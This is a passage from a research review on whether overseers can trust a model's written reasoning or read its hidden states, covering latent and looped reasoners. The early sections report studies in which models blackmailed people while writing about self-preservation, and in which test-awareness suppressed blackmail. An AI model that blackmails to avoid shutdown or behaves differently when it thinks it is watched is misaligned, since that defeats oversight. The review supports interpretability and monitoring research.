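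Models often restate an idea after someone removes it, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the chain. They call the number of attempts the sentence's *resilience*. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival matters more than ethics, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the distribution of outcomes, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect.

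An overseer who read only these chains might conclude that the models blackmailed people because they wanted to survive. The test, which required no access to hidden states, suggests that writing this down made almost no difference. But it doesn't show whether survival was the motive. A model could represent the threat of shutdown internally and act on it whether or not it mentions survival, and deleting the sentence about survival would then have no effect.

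The same researchers found that the source of a replacement sentence matters. They tried to discourage blackmail by inserting doubts, ethical considerations and similar thoughts into the chain. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. Sentences the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The immediate effects were closer, as the plan changed after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the resampled ones. Models may often detect an unfamiliar sentence and then return to their original plan. Tests like Lanham and colleagues' inserted mistakes could therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its text, just as steering can mislead when it pushes a hidden state outside its normal range.

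Text also permits a form of patching. Macar and colleagues took reasoning chains in which a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it, and copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small decisions, such as which facts to recall. Hinted chains also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, so the model may have been less inclined to reconsider. A reader would struggle to find the hint's influence in any single sentence, but the text still carried it after the hint was removed.

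### An answer that precedes the reasoning

Sometimes the hidden states show that a model was already leaning towards an answer before it wrote anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They took the hidden state at the last token before the chain of thought and averaged it separately over questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between these averages gave them a direction:

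$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They predicted the answer to a new question from how closely its hidden state aligned with $w$. The table shows results averaged over the five models. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that changed when the researchers replaced the chain with an ellipsis or with a similar chain that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Accuracy gain from writing (points) | Probe AUC | Changed without the text | Changed by misleading text |
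|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Judging sports statements | 9.4 | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

For anachronisms and social behaviour, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly and writing barely helped, so the text here is probably mostly rationalisation. But misleading text changed 68% of answers about anachronisms, so the models still used the text. An early answer can be a starting point that later text overrides. The sports questions also show this, since the probe predicted answers accurately even though writing raised the models' accuracy by nine points. This is further reason to doubt what Zhu and colleagues inferred from their probe on Qwen.

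Cox and colleagues attribute the probe's weaker performance on logical deduction to models working out the answer as they write. But when they removed that text in their own test, only 6% of correct answers changed, which complicates this explanation. The models may often be able to work out the answer in one pass when asked, without having stored it in advance.

To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of $w$ to the hidden states while the model wrote. This reversed more answers than adding random directions of the same size. Sometimes the written reasoning changed to support the new answer. Asked about a sentence involving Lionel Messi and basketball, a steered model wrote that Messi was a basketball player and then gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the model wrote correct premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. An overseer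 with access to the hidden states could recognise both as rationalisation, but one with only the text might mistake the false premise for an ordinary error.

The steering results are less clear than the probe results. Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including the answer, so part of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards "yes" or "no". They also used a language model to classify 200 of the steered responses, and it labelled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. This is what one would expect if strong steering had often damaged the steered model's reasoning.

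The method also worked poorly on GPT-OSS 20B, the only model in the study trained specifically to reason. Its probe was accurate only for anachronisms, and steering had little more effect than steering in random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason rely more on what they write. Most of the evidence that answers are fixed in advance therefore comes from small models without that training.

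### Reading an ordinary model with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that researchers can read and edit the hidden states of a large text model. It studies Anthropic's Claude models with a new tool, the *Jacobian lens*. Vocabulary projection often fails in earlier layers because it treats an intermediate state as the final one, so the Jacobian lens first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the state.

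A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For a layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how changes to the hidden state $h_\ell$ affect the final hidden state at the same position and at later ones. They average this over positions and 1,000 passages of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

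Here $t'$ is position $t$ or any later one, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step before output. If $J_\ell$ leaves the state unchanged, the lens reduces to vocabulary projection. The lens gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging over contexts is meant to separate a concept the model could put into words from what it's about to say in one particular sentence.

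For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction at each layer, so researchers can also replace one concept with another. If $V$ contains the directions for "spider" and "ant", they calculate how much of each the state contains, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two amounts:

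$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the entries of $c$. The rest of the state stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unstated intermediate concept, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the "spider" direction changes the output only because that direction already contains some of the answer "8". They swapped the answers as well, and found that the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than the answers did, which suggests that the model used "spider" to work out "8". In a harder example, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. The lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

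Cywiński and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CODI. The percentages aren't comparable because the tasks differ. But the Claude models are far larger than the latent reasoners in the previous section, and the test didn't require removing the Claude models' written reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues also found concepts that the models hadn't mentioned. While Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "survival", "shutdown", "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed directions for words like the last two, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. So the model's recognition of the test helped prevent blackmail. The researchers didn't run the same test on the survival concepts, so we don't know whether an unwritten motive of self-preservation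 affects what models do in this scenario.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) also applied the method to a model from outside Anthropic. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a standard model with 64 layers, as a baseline for their work on looped models. In a question about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", they could recover "Italy", which wasn't in the prompt, from a hidden state 39 layers before the lens's target.

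The lens covers only part of what a model computes. The representations it identifies account for at most about 10% of the variation in hidden states, and the model can do many tasks without them. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed a prompt about a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might also become so automatic that it bypasses the representations the lens can identify.

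Each direction also stands for a single token, so the lens shows "prompt" and "injection" separately when the model recognises a prompt injection (an attempt to insert unauthorised instructions). It can't show how concepts relate. Swaps worked poorly for number words, and readings from the first third of the layers were mostly meaningless. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, introduces the work by contrasting thoughts that people can describe with processing they can't. Overseers still can't inspect most of the second kind of processing in a model.

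### When the text has to carry the computation

Written reasoning is most useful to an overseer when the model couldn't have reached its answer without it. As the first section explained, a chain of hidden operations in an ordinary transformer can't be longer than its stack of layers unless it passes through a written token. Suppose the model can carry out at most $k$ dependent steps in one pass, and a problem requires $n$ steps that each need the result of the one before. The model then has to pass results through text at least

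$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{k} \right\rceil - 1$$

times, where the brackets mean rounding up. Opus 4.5 managed three arithmetic steps in one pass in the example above. If that were its limit, a calculation with twelve dependent steps would need at least three tokens that carry intermediate results.

An overseer can't infer $n$ from the length of a worked solution. Adding sixteen numbers one at a time takes fifteen steps, but a network could add them in pairs and finish in four rounds. A model may also recognise the problem and recall the answer. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model needs its text, as Dhoot and colleagues did by comparing accuracy with and without the text.

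Gurnee and colleagues found related evidence when they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position. Sonnet 4.5 then did much worse on school mathematics when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. They suggest that a model has less need to hold intermediate results internally when it has written them down.

The argument shows only that some information has to pass through the tokens, not that a person can understand it. Paraphrasing can test for a hidden code, since rewording should destroy one. But even text that carries a calculation can leave out anything the model can work out in a single pass, such as the fact that someone is threatening to shut it down. An overseer may therefore learn how a model reached a number but not why it chose to pursue a goal.

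Even when a model needs its chain of thought, the later sentences may have no effect on the answer. Bogdan and colleagues excluded everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. An overseer could use a similar rule to find where reasoning has stopped affecting the result. As models can do more in one pass, this point should come earlier on a given problem, and more of the text could be rationalisation. Adding loops to a model should have the same effect.

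### Would overseers do better without the text?

The evidence that text can mislead doesn't make a strong case for removing it. Macar and colleagues tested the text itself and found that a stated reason had almost no effect, and Cox and colleagues detected early answers with a probe. In both cases, comparing the text with something else showed where it was misleading. An overseer could also have a monitor read only the hidden states, then investigate when its conclusions differ from what the model wrote. These comparisons aren't possible with a latent reasoner because it has no written reasoning to compare.

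Removing the written reasoning might help an overseer who would otherwise trust it without checking, but only if they could read the hidden states instead.

Latent reasoners produce fewer states to interpret. In Bogdan and colleagues' study, an average chain had about 4,200 tokens and the model had 48 layers, which makes roughly 200,000 hidden states. Coconut on GPT-2 small has six latent thoughts and 12 layers, which makes 72 hidden states at its latent positions. But most of this difference comes from differences in model size and problem difficulty, and written reasoning also has text that helps an overseer decide which states to examine.

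A text reasoner's states may also be easier to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may represent concepts in a form close to words because producing tokens is the only way they can act. If so, a model that reasons for long stretches without producing tokens would be less likely to keep its intermediate results in that form. Coconut and CODI don't settle this, because both learned from written solutions, which may explain some of the readability of their latent states.

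It is also unclear whether removing text simplifies the computation. A latent reasoner doesn't have to produce grammatical sentences or repeat itself for a reader, so some processing might disappear. But any computation that relied on the text has to happen elsewhere. If writing down intermediate results reduces how much a model has to hold internally, removing the text should leave more for interpretability methods to explain.

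### What a continuous chain allows

The best reply for latent reasoning is that its steps form a continuous chain, so researchers can calculate how a small change to Coconut's first latent thought affects the answer. Let $a$ be the probability of a given answer and $e_1, \dots, e_k$ the latent thoughts. Along the route from each thought to the next, the effect is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial e_k}\,\frac{\partial e_k}{\partial e_{k-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial e_2}{\partial e_1}$$

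The full gradient also includes routes that skip some of the thoughts, and one backward pass computes all of it. A patch to the first thought likewise affects every later thought without having to change a word in between.

In a text reasoner, the choice of a word interrupts this route. A small change to a hidden state may leave the next word the same, or it may tip the choice to a different word and send the rest of the chain in another direction. The average effect over many possible chains still has a gradient. If $x$ is the text that the model writes after the hidden state $h$, then

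$$\nabla_h\,\mathbb{E}_x[a] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,a\,\nabla_h \log p(x \mid h) + \nabla_h a\,\big]$$

The second term is the effect of $h$ through the cached keys and values when the text stays the same. Researchers can calculate this effect exactly for any given text, as they can for a latent reasoner. The first term is the effect of changing which words the model writes, which researchers have to estimate by sampling many chains.

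That makes tests on text noisy, and they take a lot of computation. If an answer appears in half of 100 continuations, the estimate of its frequency has a standard error of five percentage points, so small effects are easy to miss. Generating 100 continuations for every sentence of an average chain in Bogdan and colleagues' study would take about 14,000 runs. If a latent reasoner always picks the most probable word when it answers, one run without a patch and one with it are enough to measure the patch's effect on that problem.

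This is an advantage for latent reasoning, but it makes effects easier to calculate, not to interpret. A gradient describes only the effects of small changes. Like Chang and colleagues' steering tests, it doesn't reveal what a direction represents. Averaging can also make exact gradients uninformative. Wang and Reid could calculate gradients through all the loops of Ouro, but the averaged lens couldn't carry a concept from one loop to the next.

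The interruption in a text reasoner is also useful for testing. Researchers can copy a written chain into a fresh prompt, as Macar and colleagues did, so that the model has to recompute its hidden states from the words and the new prompt. Any remaining influence from the original run must have passed through the text. Copying a latent thought into another run also copies everything else in the vector.

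## Can one circuit explain every step of a model that reuses its weights?

A looped model applies the same block of layers on every pass, so its hidden state follows a fixed rule:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after $t$ loops, $x$ is the input and $F$ is the block. The argument from weight tying is that $F$ never changes, so a full account of what it does to every possible state would explain loops 1, 4 and 64 at once. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own parameters, so explaining layer 5 leaves layer 30 unexplained.

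The argument is valid, but explaining $F$ completely means explaining nearly the whole network. In practice, researchers find circuits that explain only one piece of the computation on the inputs they have studied. Applying the same $F$ in every loop doesn't guarantee that a circuit found in one loop will also be active in the next.

### Same weights, same circuit, same step

Three claims about looped models are easy to confuse:

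1. Every loop uses the same weights.
2. Every loop uses the same circuit.
3. Every loop performs one step of an algorithm.

Only the claim about weights follows from the architecture. Suppose a looped model solves the egg problem in two loops, multiplying 4 by 12 in the first and subtracting 5 in the second. It performs one step per loop, but the block has to contain one circuit for multiplying and another for subtracting. A different model might use the same circuit in every loop and complete two steps in each, or none once it has solved the problem.

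If $F$ were linear, changing the state by $\delta$ would change the output by $A\delta$ in every loop, for some fixed matrix $A$. In a transformer, a small $\delta$ changes the output by roughly $J(s)\,\delta$, where the Jacobian $J(s)$ depends on the current state $s$. The state determines the attention weights and which neurons become active, so different loops can use different parts of the block.

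Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, tested how far the state can redirect a block. Their models read a list of arrows between nodes and had to report the node reached after following eight arrows from a given start. The researchers froze the weights of a six-loop model, let it finish, applied a learned linear map to the vector at each position, and then ran one extra loop. The map treats each position separately, so it can't follow an arrow itself. With one map, the extra loop moved one node further in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without a map. With another, it moved two nodes further in 98.2%.

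Much of the difference came from attention. When the researchers gave a one-step run the attention patterns of a two-step run but kept the one-step run's values, the share of two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%, averaged over three models. The same frozen weights can therefore perform different operations depending on the state they receive. The researchers trained the maps for this purpose and chose models that already advanced at both speeds, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model switches operations on its own.

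Training can make a block more uniform. Wu and colleagues trained some models to give the correct node after every loop. With a map, these models took one step in 100% of cases and two steps in only 13.2%, compared with 66.5% and 50.5% for models trained only on the final answer. A developer might be able to train a model to do the same thing in every loop, at least on tasks where the correct intermediate results are known.

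### Text models reuse their weights too

The update rule also describes models that reason in text. Each time GPT-2 produces a token, it runs the same 12 layers on a slightly longer text. If the state is the text so far, the next state depends on the current one through a fixed function, apart from the random choice of a token. Coconut also reuses its whole stack of layers, once for each latent thought. But reusing layers doesn't imply that one circuit explains everything GPT-2 writes, or every step of a looped model.

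Looping lets a model reuse its layers within a single position. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" without writing anything first, a model has to look up the state and then the capital. In an ordinary transformer, the second lookup depends on "Texas", so it has to happen in a later layer. The model may therefore have to store facts about places twice, and researchers may have to find two circuits. A looped model can use the same layers for both lookups. An ordinary model can do this too if it writes "Texas" first, because the next position starts again from the first layer. An overseer can then also read the intermediate result.

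In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) make this equivalence exact for a model they designed by hand. The model simulates a simple machine that keeps symbols in several queues. At each step, the machine reads the symbol at the front of every queue, looks up what to do in a fixed table, and adds a symbol to the back of every queue. In the model, attention fetches the symbols and the feedforward step acts as the table.

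With one loop per token, the model writes down every step of the machine. With $L$ loops, it writes down every $L$-th step and carries out the rest in hidden states, so 64 steps would take 64 tokens with one loop but eight tokens with eight loops. The same circuit explains every step in both versions, so looping doesn't make the circuit any simpler here, and using eight loops removes seven of every eight steps from the text. Zhou and Lu prove only that such a model can exist, and they didn't train one.

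### Fewer layers to untangle

A looped model has fewer distinct layers to study than an ordinary model of the same depth, even if each loop does something different. In the comments on *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* (Biddulph, 2025), a LessWrong post, one reader suggested that reasoning in hidden states could let a model be smaller and therefore easier to interpret. Someone who replied doubted that the effect would be large, but said it might be more than proportional to the reduction in size, because the parts of a network depend on each other and the work of understanding those dependencies may grow with the square of the number of parts, or faster.

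Counting pairs of layers gives a rough idea of how much reusing weights could reduce what there is to explain. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector that every later layer reads, so a stack of 192 different layers has 192 × 191 / 2 = 18,336 pairs in which one layer can directly affect another. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B reaches the same depth by running 48 layers four times. Each layer can affect any of the 48, including itself, on a later loop, which makes 48 × 48 = 2,304 pairs, about an eighth as many.

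The saving is smaller if the same pair of layers exchanges different information in different loops. It also depends on whether the looped model replaces a deeper model or one of the same size. An ordinary 48-layer model has only 1,128 such pairs, so adding loops to it gives researchers more to analyze.

The reader who proposed the idea later accepted that it has another drawback. If the model no longer has to put intermediate results into words, it might become smaller by losing the part that made it readable.

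### A mechanism that repeats in a Sokoban player

The best evidence that researchers can find a repeated mechanism comes from a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered this network, which had learned the game by reinforcement learning. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, using the same weights on each pass. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers in the shape of the board.

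The researchers found that many channels store a plan directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the network plans to push a box right from that square. They call these path channels. The mechanism that repeats is a small grid of weights, a *plan extension kernel*, that carries a plan from one square to the next. For a single row of the board, a much simplified version of the rule is

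$$r_{t+1}(x) = \phi\big(w_f\, r_t(x-1) + w_b\, r_t(x+1) + b(x)\big)$$

where $r_t(x)$ is the "box right" value at square $x$ and $\phi$ keeps the result within limits. The weight $w_f$ extends a plan forwards, since a box pushed right from $x-1$ arrives at $x$ and may continue. The weight $w_b$ extends a plan backwards from the target, since a box that has to leave $x+1$ must first get there. The term $b(x)$ contains signals from the board, which start plans at boxes and targets and put negative values at walls.

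A plan therefore grows from both ends until the parts meet. When part of it hits a wall, the same kernels carry the negative value back along the path and erase that part, so the network can try another route. If two directions compete for the same square, other weights make the stronger one suppress the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random set of 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%. They also edited the channels for box and agent movements, which made the network choose a different move in 88.1% of cases. To test the account of backtracking, they changed negative values at obstacles to positive ones. This stopped the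 network from erasing the neighbouring part of the plan in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones.

They also used the mechanism to predict behaviour that would otherwise seem odd. The network usually takes the shortest path, but the kernels contain nothing that measures length. A short plan normally wins because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers put two unfinished plans into the hidden state, one for a path of length 13 and one for a path of length 7, with two squares missing from each. The network took the longer path. When they left a third square out of the longer path, the network took the shorter one.

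Every pass uses the same weights, so changing them once affects every pass. The network could solve a zigzag level only on boards up to 15 squares wide, because its plans faded as they grew. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 squares. Larger factors could trap the network in a wrong plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks they trained separately. This is probably as close as anyone has come to explaining many steps with one mechanism. But the network doesn't do the same thing on every pass. One channel detects the agent's position on the first pass, and the channels that send the next move to the output become strongly active only on the last pass. The researchers also couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels or explain when the network switches from one box to another.

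The architecture made the mechanism easier to find. The hidden state has the same layout as the board, and the network applies the same kernels at every square and on every pass. A language model's vectors have no comparable layout.

### A frontier that moves at a constant speed

Looped transformers can also learn a repeated procedure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained about 170 models, most of them on problems in which the model combines a sequence of elements from a mathematical group. One of the groups, $S_4$, consists of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects. The model reads a list of rearrangements $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and has to give, at every position $i$, the overall result of the first $i$:

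$$p_i = g_1 \circ g_2 \circ \cdots \circ g_i$$

A model with tied weights could do this in several ways. It could work from left to right, using $p_{16}$ and $g_{17}$ to get $p_{17}$. It could also combine neighbouring elements in parallel, then neighbouring pairs, then groups of four, and so on, which would solve 32 positions in five rounds.

Every model that learned to combine elements of $S_4$, or of a 60-element group called $A_5$, worked from left to right. After each loop, the correct answers formed an unbroken series from the first position, and the series grew by a roughly constant number of positions per loop. Zhang and colleagues call its leading edge the computation frontier. If its speed is $v$ positions per loop, the model solves position $i$ after about $\lceil i/v \rceil$ loops and the whole input after about $\lceil n/v \rceil$. With 32 positions and a speed of 2, the frontier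 moves like this:

| Loops completed | Positions solved | Solved by the next loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 1–8 | 9–10 |
| 8 | 1–16 | 17–18 |
| 15 | 1–30 | 31–32 |
| 16 | 1–32 | none |

Loop 9 does for positions 17 and 18 what loop 3 does for positions 5 and 6. This is the kind of repetition the one-circuit argument depends on, even though each loop completes two steps of the left-to-right method instead of one.

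The speed depends on training. A model trained on inputs of length $n$ with $T$ loops has to solve at least $n/T$ positions per loop to finish, and Zhang and colleagues measured speeds close to this minimum. On $S_4$, small models trained with twice as many loops as positions advanced 0.51 positions per loop. The speed was 1.00 with equal numbers, 2.00 with half as many loops as positions, and 4.00 with a quarter as many. Retraining $A_5$ models on a tighter schedule doubled their speed from one position per loop to two. The architecture therefore doesn't determine the number of steps in a loop, and an overseer would have to measure it for each model.

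A different training schedule produced models very close to the example in the table. The schedule allowed only about eight loops for 32 positions, but shorter inputs required fewer positions per loop, and the small $S_4$ models settled at about two. On 32 positions, they got 69% of the answers right after eight loops and 97% after 16, but only 78% after 48. An account of how the frontier moves explains the first 16 loops, but not why the same block later damages answers it had already worked out.

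To check that the frontier was more than a pattern in the output, the researchers changed the hidden state at one position after a given loop and let the model continue. The change disrupted later positions that the frontier had not yet reached, but not those it had already passed. The boundary between these two groups moved at the measured speed. Most of the influence passed through attention in the first layer of the block.

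These tests also showed that models with the same kind of frontier can treat finished answers differently. When the researchers damaged a stored answer behind the frontier, one $A_5$ model repaired it almost every time, but three other models lost it in at least 95% of cases. The model that repaired it must be recomputing its earlier answers, whereas the others apparently keep them without recomputing. The frontier describes what each loop achieves, and attention in the first layer explains part of how the loop achieves it. Zhang and colleagues did not trace a full circuit for combining two elements or show that every loop uses the same one.

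### Why similar loops may prove little

A natural way to look for a shared circuit is to compare loops and see whether the same components are active. Zhang and colleagues warn that such comparisons can succeed for an uninformative reason. Suppose the state stops changing after loop $\tau$, so that it has reached a fixed point $s^*$:

$$F(s^*, x) = s^*$$

Once the state settles at $s^*$, every later loop receives it and returns it unchanged. Each of these loops has the same active neurons, the same attention pattern and the same Jacobian, $J(s^*)$. A circuit traced in loop 20 will therefore match one traced in loop 21, and skipping either loop will not change the result. This would be true whatever the model did before it settled.

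Suppose two models each run for 24 loops on 32 positions. The first advances two positions per loop and finishes after loop 16. The second recalls all the answers from training in loop 1 and does nothing afterwards. If both have settled by loop 17, the later loops within each model will be identical to one another. A researcher who compared only those loops might wrongly conclude that the second model, like the first, uses a repeated algorithm.

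The problem arose in 64 models that Zhang and colleagues trained on two simple tasks with binary numbers. All the models answered perfectly on inputs of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. In the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping a loop never changed a correct answer. The correlation between each similarity measure and accuracy on longer inputs was at most 0.32 in either direction.

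The researchers instead recorded the first loop after which the answer at each position stopped changing. If this number stays the same as inputs get longer, the model is using a shortcut or refining all its answers together. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model is working through the positions in order. Measures based on these early loops predicted which models would do well on longer inputs. Among 16 models trained on $S_4$ with the tight schedule, the correlation with accuracy on longer inputs was 0.87 for the speed of the frontier and −0.02 for the similarity of successive states. Similarity was more informative on $A_5$, where some models had failed to learn the task.

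The warning also matters for language models. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), Huginn's states tend towards fixed points, and different tokens settle after different numbers of loops.

### One loop, one step?

Researchers can examine early loops more closely when they know what each intermediate result should be. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used a walk around a cycle of 16 nodes, similar to the walk in Wu and colleagues' study, and trained probes to detect each node along the way. On an eight-step walk, a model with a four-layer block and eight loops advanced about one node per loop. It took roughly two loops to reach the first node, then caught up by passing two nodes in a later loop. A model with only four loops passed several nodes in each loop.

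Weight tying made the intermediate results easier to find. An ordinary 32-layer model with eight times as many parameters could learn the task at a lower learning rate, but its intermediate results didn't appear in a steady progression. On walks of four steps, all the intermediate nodes and the answer became detectable between layers 26 and 30. In the looped model, they appeared one after another over the first 16 layers. This comparison favours looped models over ordinary ones that reason silently, but neither kind of model in the study wrote out its steps.

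To test whether the looped model used these results, Sesodia and colleagues also patched in the state from a walk around the same cycle that started at a different node. Two of the three models always finished the other walk if the patch came after the second loop or later. The third did so only if the patch came after the sixth.

In a stricter test, the researchers copied the state from a walk around a different cycle. If the state stores only the current node, and the block follows the next arrow in the input, the model should continue from the copied node along its own cycle. This happened in only one of five models. The state may therefore contain more than the current node, or later loops may depend on something the researchers didn't copy. These models also receive a learned signal for the loop number, so their update rule is $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x, t)$. The same weights could do different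 things in loops 2 and 6 even if the rest of the state were identical.

### Why language may be different

All these tasks have a known correct result at each step, so researchers can count solved positions or train a probe for the third node. Sesodia and colleagues point out that natural text has no such ground truth. If someone asks a looped model why a company's sales fell, nobody knows what its state should represent after two loops, so nobody can measure how many steps it has completed.

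The tasks also consist of one operation repeated many times, which rewards a model for learning a single circuit and reusing it. But answering a question in ordinary language may require the model to work out what a pronoun refers to, recall a fact and compare two dates. A looped block would need circuits for all of these, plus some way for the state to select among them. An overseer who knew that the weights were the same in each loop still wouldn't know which circuit was active.

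The amount of computation needed also varies in language training. One token may need almost none and the next several steps, but a model trained with a fixed number of loops has to handle both. Zhang and colleagues' models advanced at a predictable speed when every input needed the same amount of computation, and learned a compromise when the amount varied.

Even on the group problems, a repeated algorithm didn't always appear. Only 8 of 22 models trained from scratch with one loop per position learned to combine long sequences from $A_5$. With $S_5$, which has 120 elements, no model succeeded under the usual schedule, but all ten did when they first learned to combine two elements. Ordinary text doesn't introduce each operation separately before combining it with others. A learned procedure can also fail after enough repetitions. On a standard test with binary sequences, two of four models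 trained on up to 32 bits were at least 96% accurate on 128 bits, but none of the four got any 256-bit sequence right.

The largest difference may be the block itself. The looped transformers that these researchers trained from scratch have at most about 26 million parameters and blocks of one to 16 layers. Wu and colleagues also tested Ouro-2.6B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters and repeats a 48-layer block only four times. But they first fine-tuned it on artificial tasks with known steps. A single pass through that block could contain a chain of different operations, and explaining that pass would take about as much work as explaining an ordinary 48-layer model.

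## Does the one-circuit argument hold in looped language models?

Weight tying could save researchers the most work in a model that repeats a small block many times. Huginn comes closest to this. Of its eight distinct layers, two run once at the start, four repeat, and two run once at the end. With 16 loops, each token passes through 2 + (4 × 16) + 2 = 68 layers, so an explanation of eight layers could in principle cover all 68. The saving is much smaller in Ouro-2.6B, which repeats all 48 of its layers.

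The table compares these models with two others that appear below. Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary Llama model that researchers converted to looping, and Parcae is a family of models designed to stay stable as they loop. Qwen3.6-27B has no loops.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers that repeat | Loops | Layers traversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 14 | 6 | 32 | 200 |
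| Parcae 770M | 18 | 6 | 8 | 60 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | none | none | 64 |

Counting layers makes Huginn look simpler than it is. Its hidden states have 5,280 numbers each, compared with 2,048 in Ouro, and it has more parameters than Ouro-2.6B despite having a sixth as many layers. Ouro-2.6B might be simpler than its 48 layers suggest, because its developers made them by duplicating 24 layers partway through training, but the copies may have learned to do different things as training continued.

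### Layers that settle into a cycle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on school mathematics problems. They measured how far the hidden state after each layer was from its value in the last loop. This distance shrank quickly in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae, but the state kept drifting in Ouro-1.4B.

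If a whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer in it has a fixed point of its own. Suppose the block has four layers, $B_1$ to $B_4$, and a loop returns the state $s^*$ unchanged:

$$B_4(B_3(B_2(B_1(s^*)))) = s^*$$

Let $y = B_1(s^*)$ be the state after the first layer. Applying $B_1$ to both sides gives

$$B_1(B_4(B_3(B_2(y)))) = y$$

So the state after the first layer is also the same in every loop, although $y$ may be very different from $s^*$. The model repeats the same cycle of four states.

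Attention settles too. Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern can change from one loop to the next only in proportion to the change in its input:

$$\|A_t - A_{t-1}\| \le C\,\|X_t - X_{t-1}\|$$

Here $X_t$ is the layer's input in loop $t$, $A_t$ is the layer's attention pattern in that loop, and $C$ depends on the layer's weights and the maximum size of its inputs. In the experiments, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops. This held even for Ouro over the first eight loops, but Ouro's patterns changed when it ran for much longer.

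The researchers also measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In ordinary transformers, the spread follows a characteristic profile across layers. A single loop of Ouro has a profile like that of an entire Llama model, and retrofitted Llama repeats the middle part of the original Llama's profile. Huginn's profile doesn't match that of any ordinary model they know of. Findings about ordinary transformers may therefore apply to each loop of Ouro, but each loop may also contain as many kinds of operation as an ordinary model.

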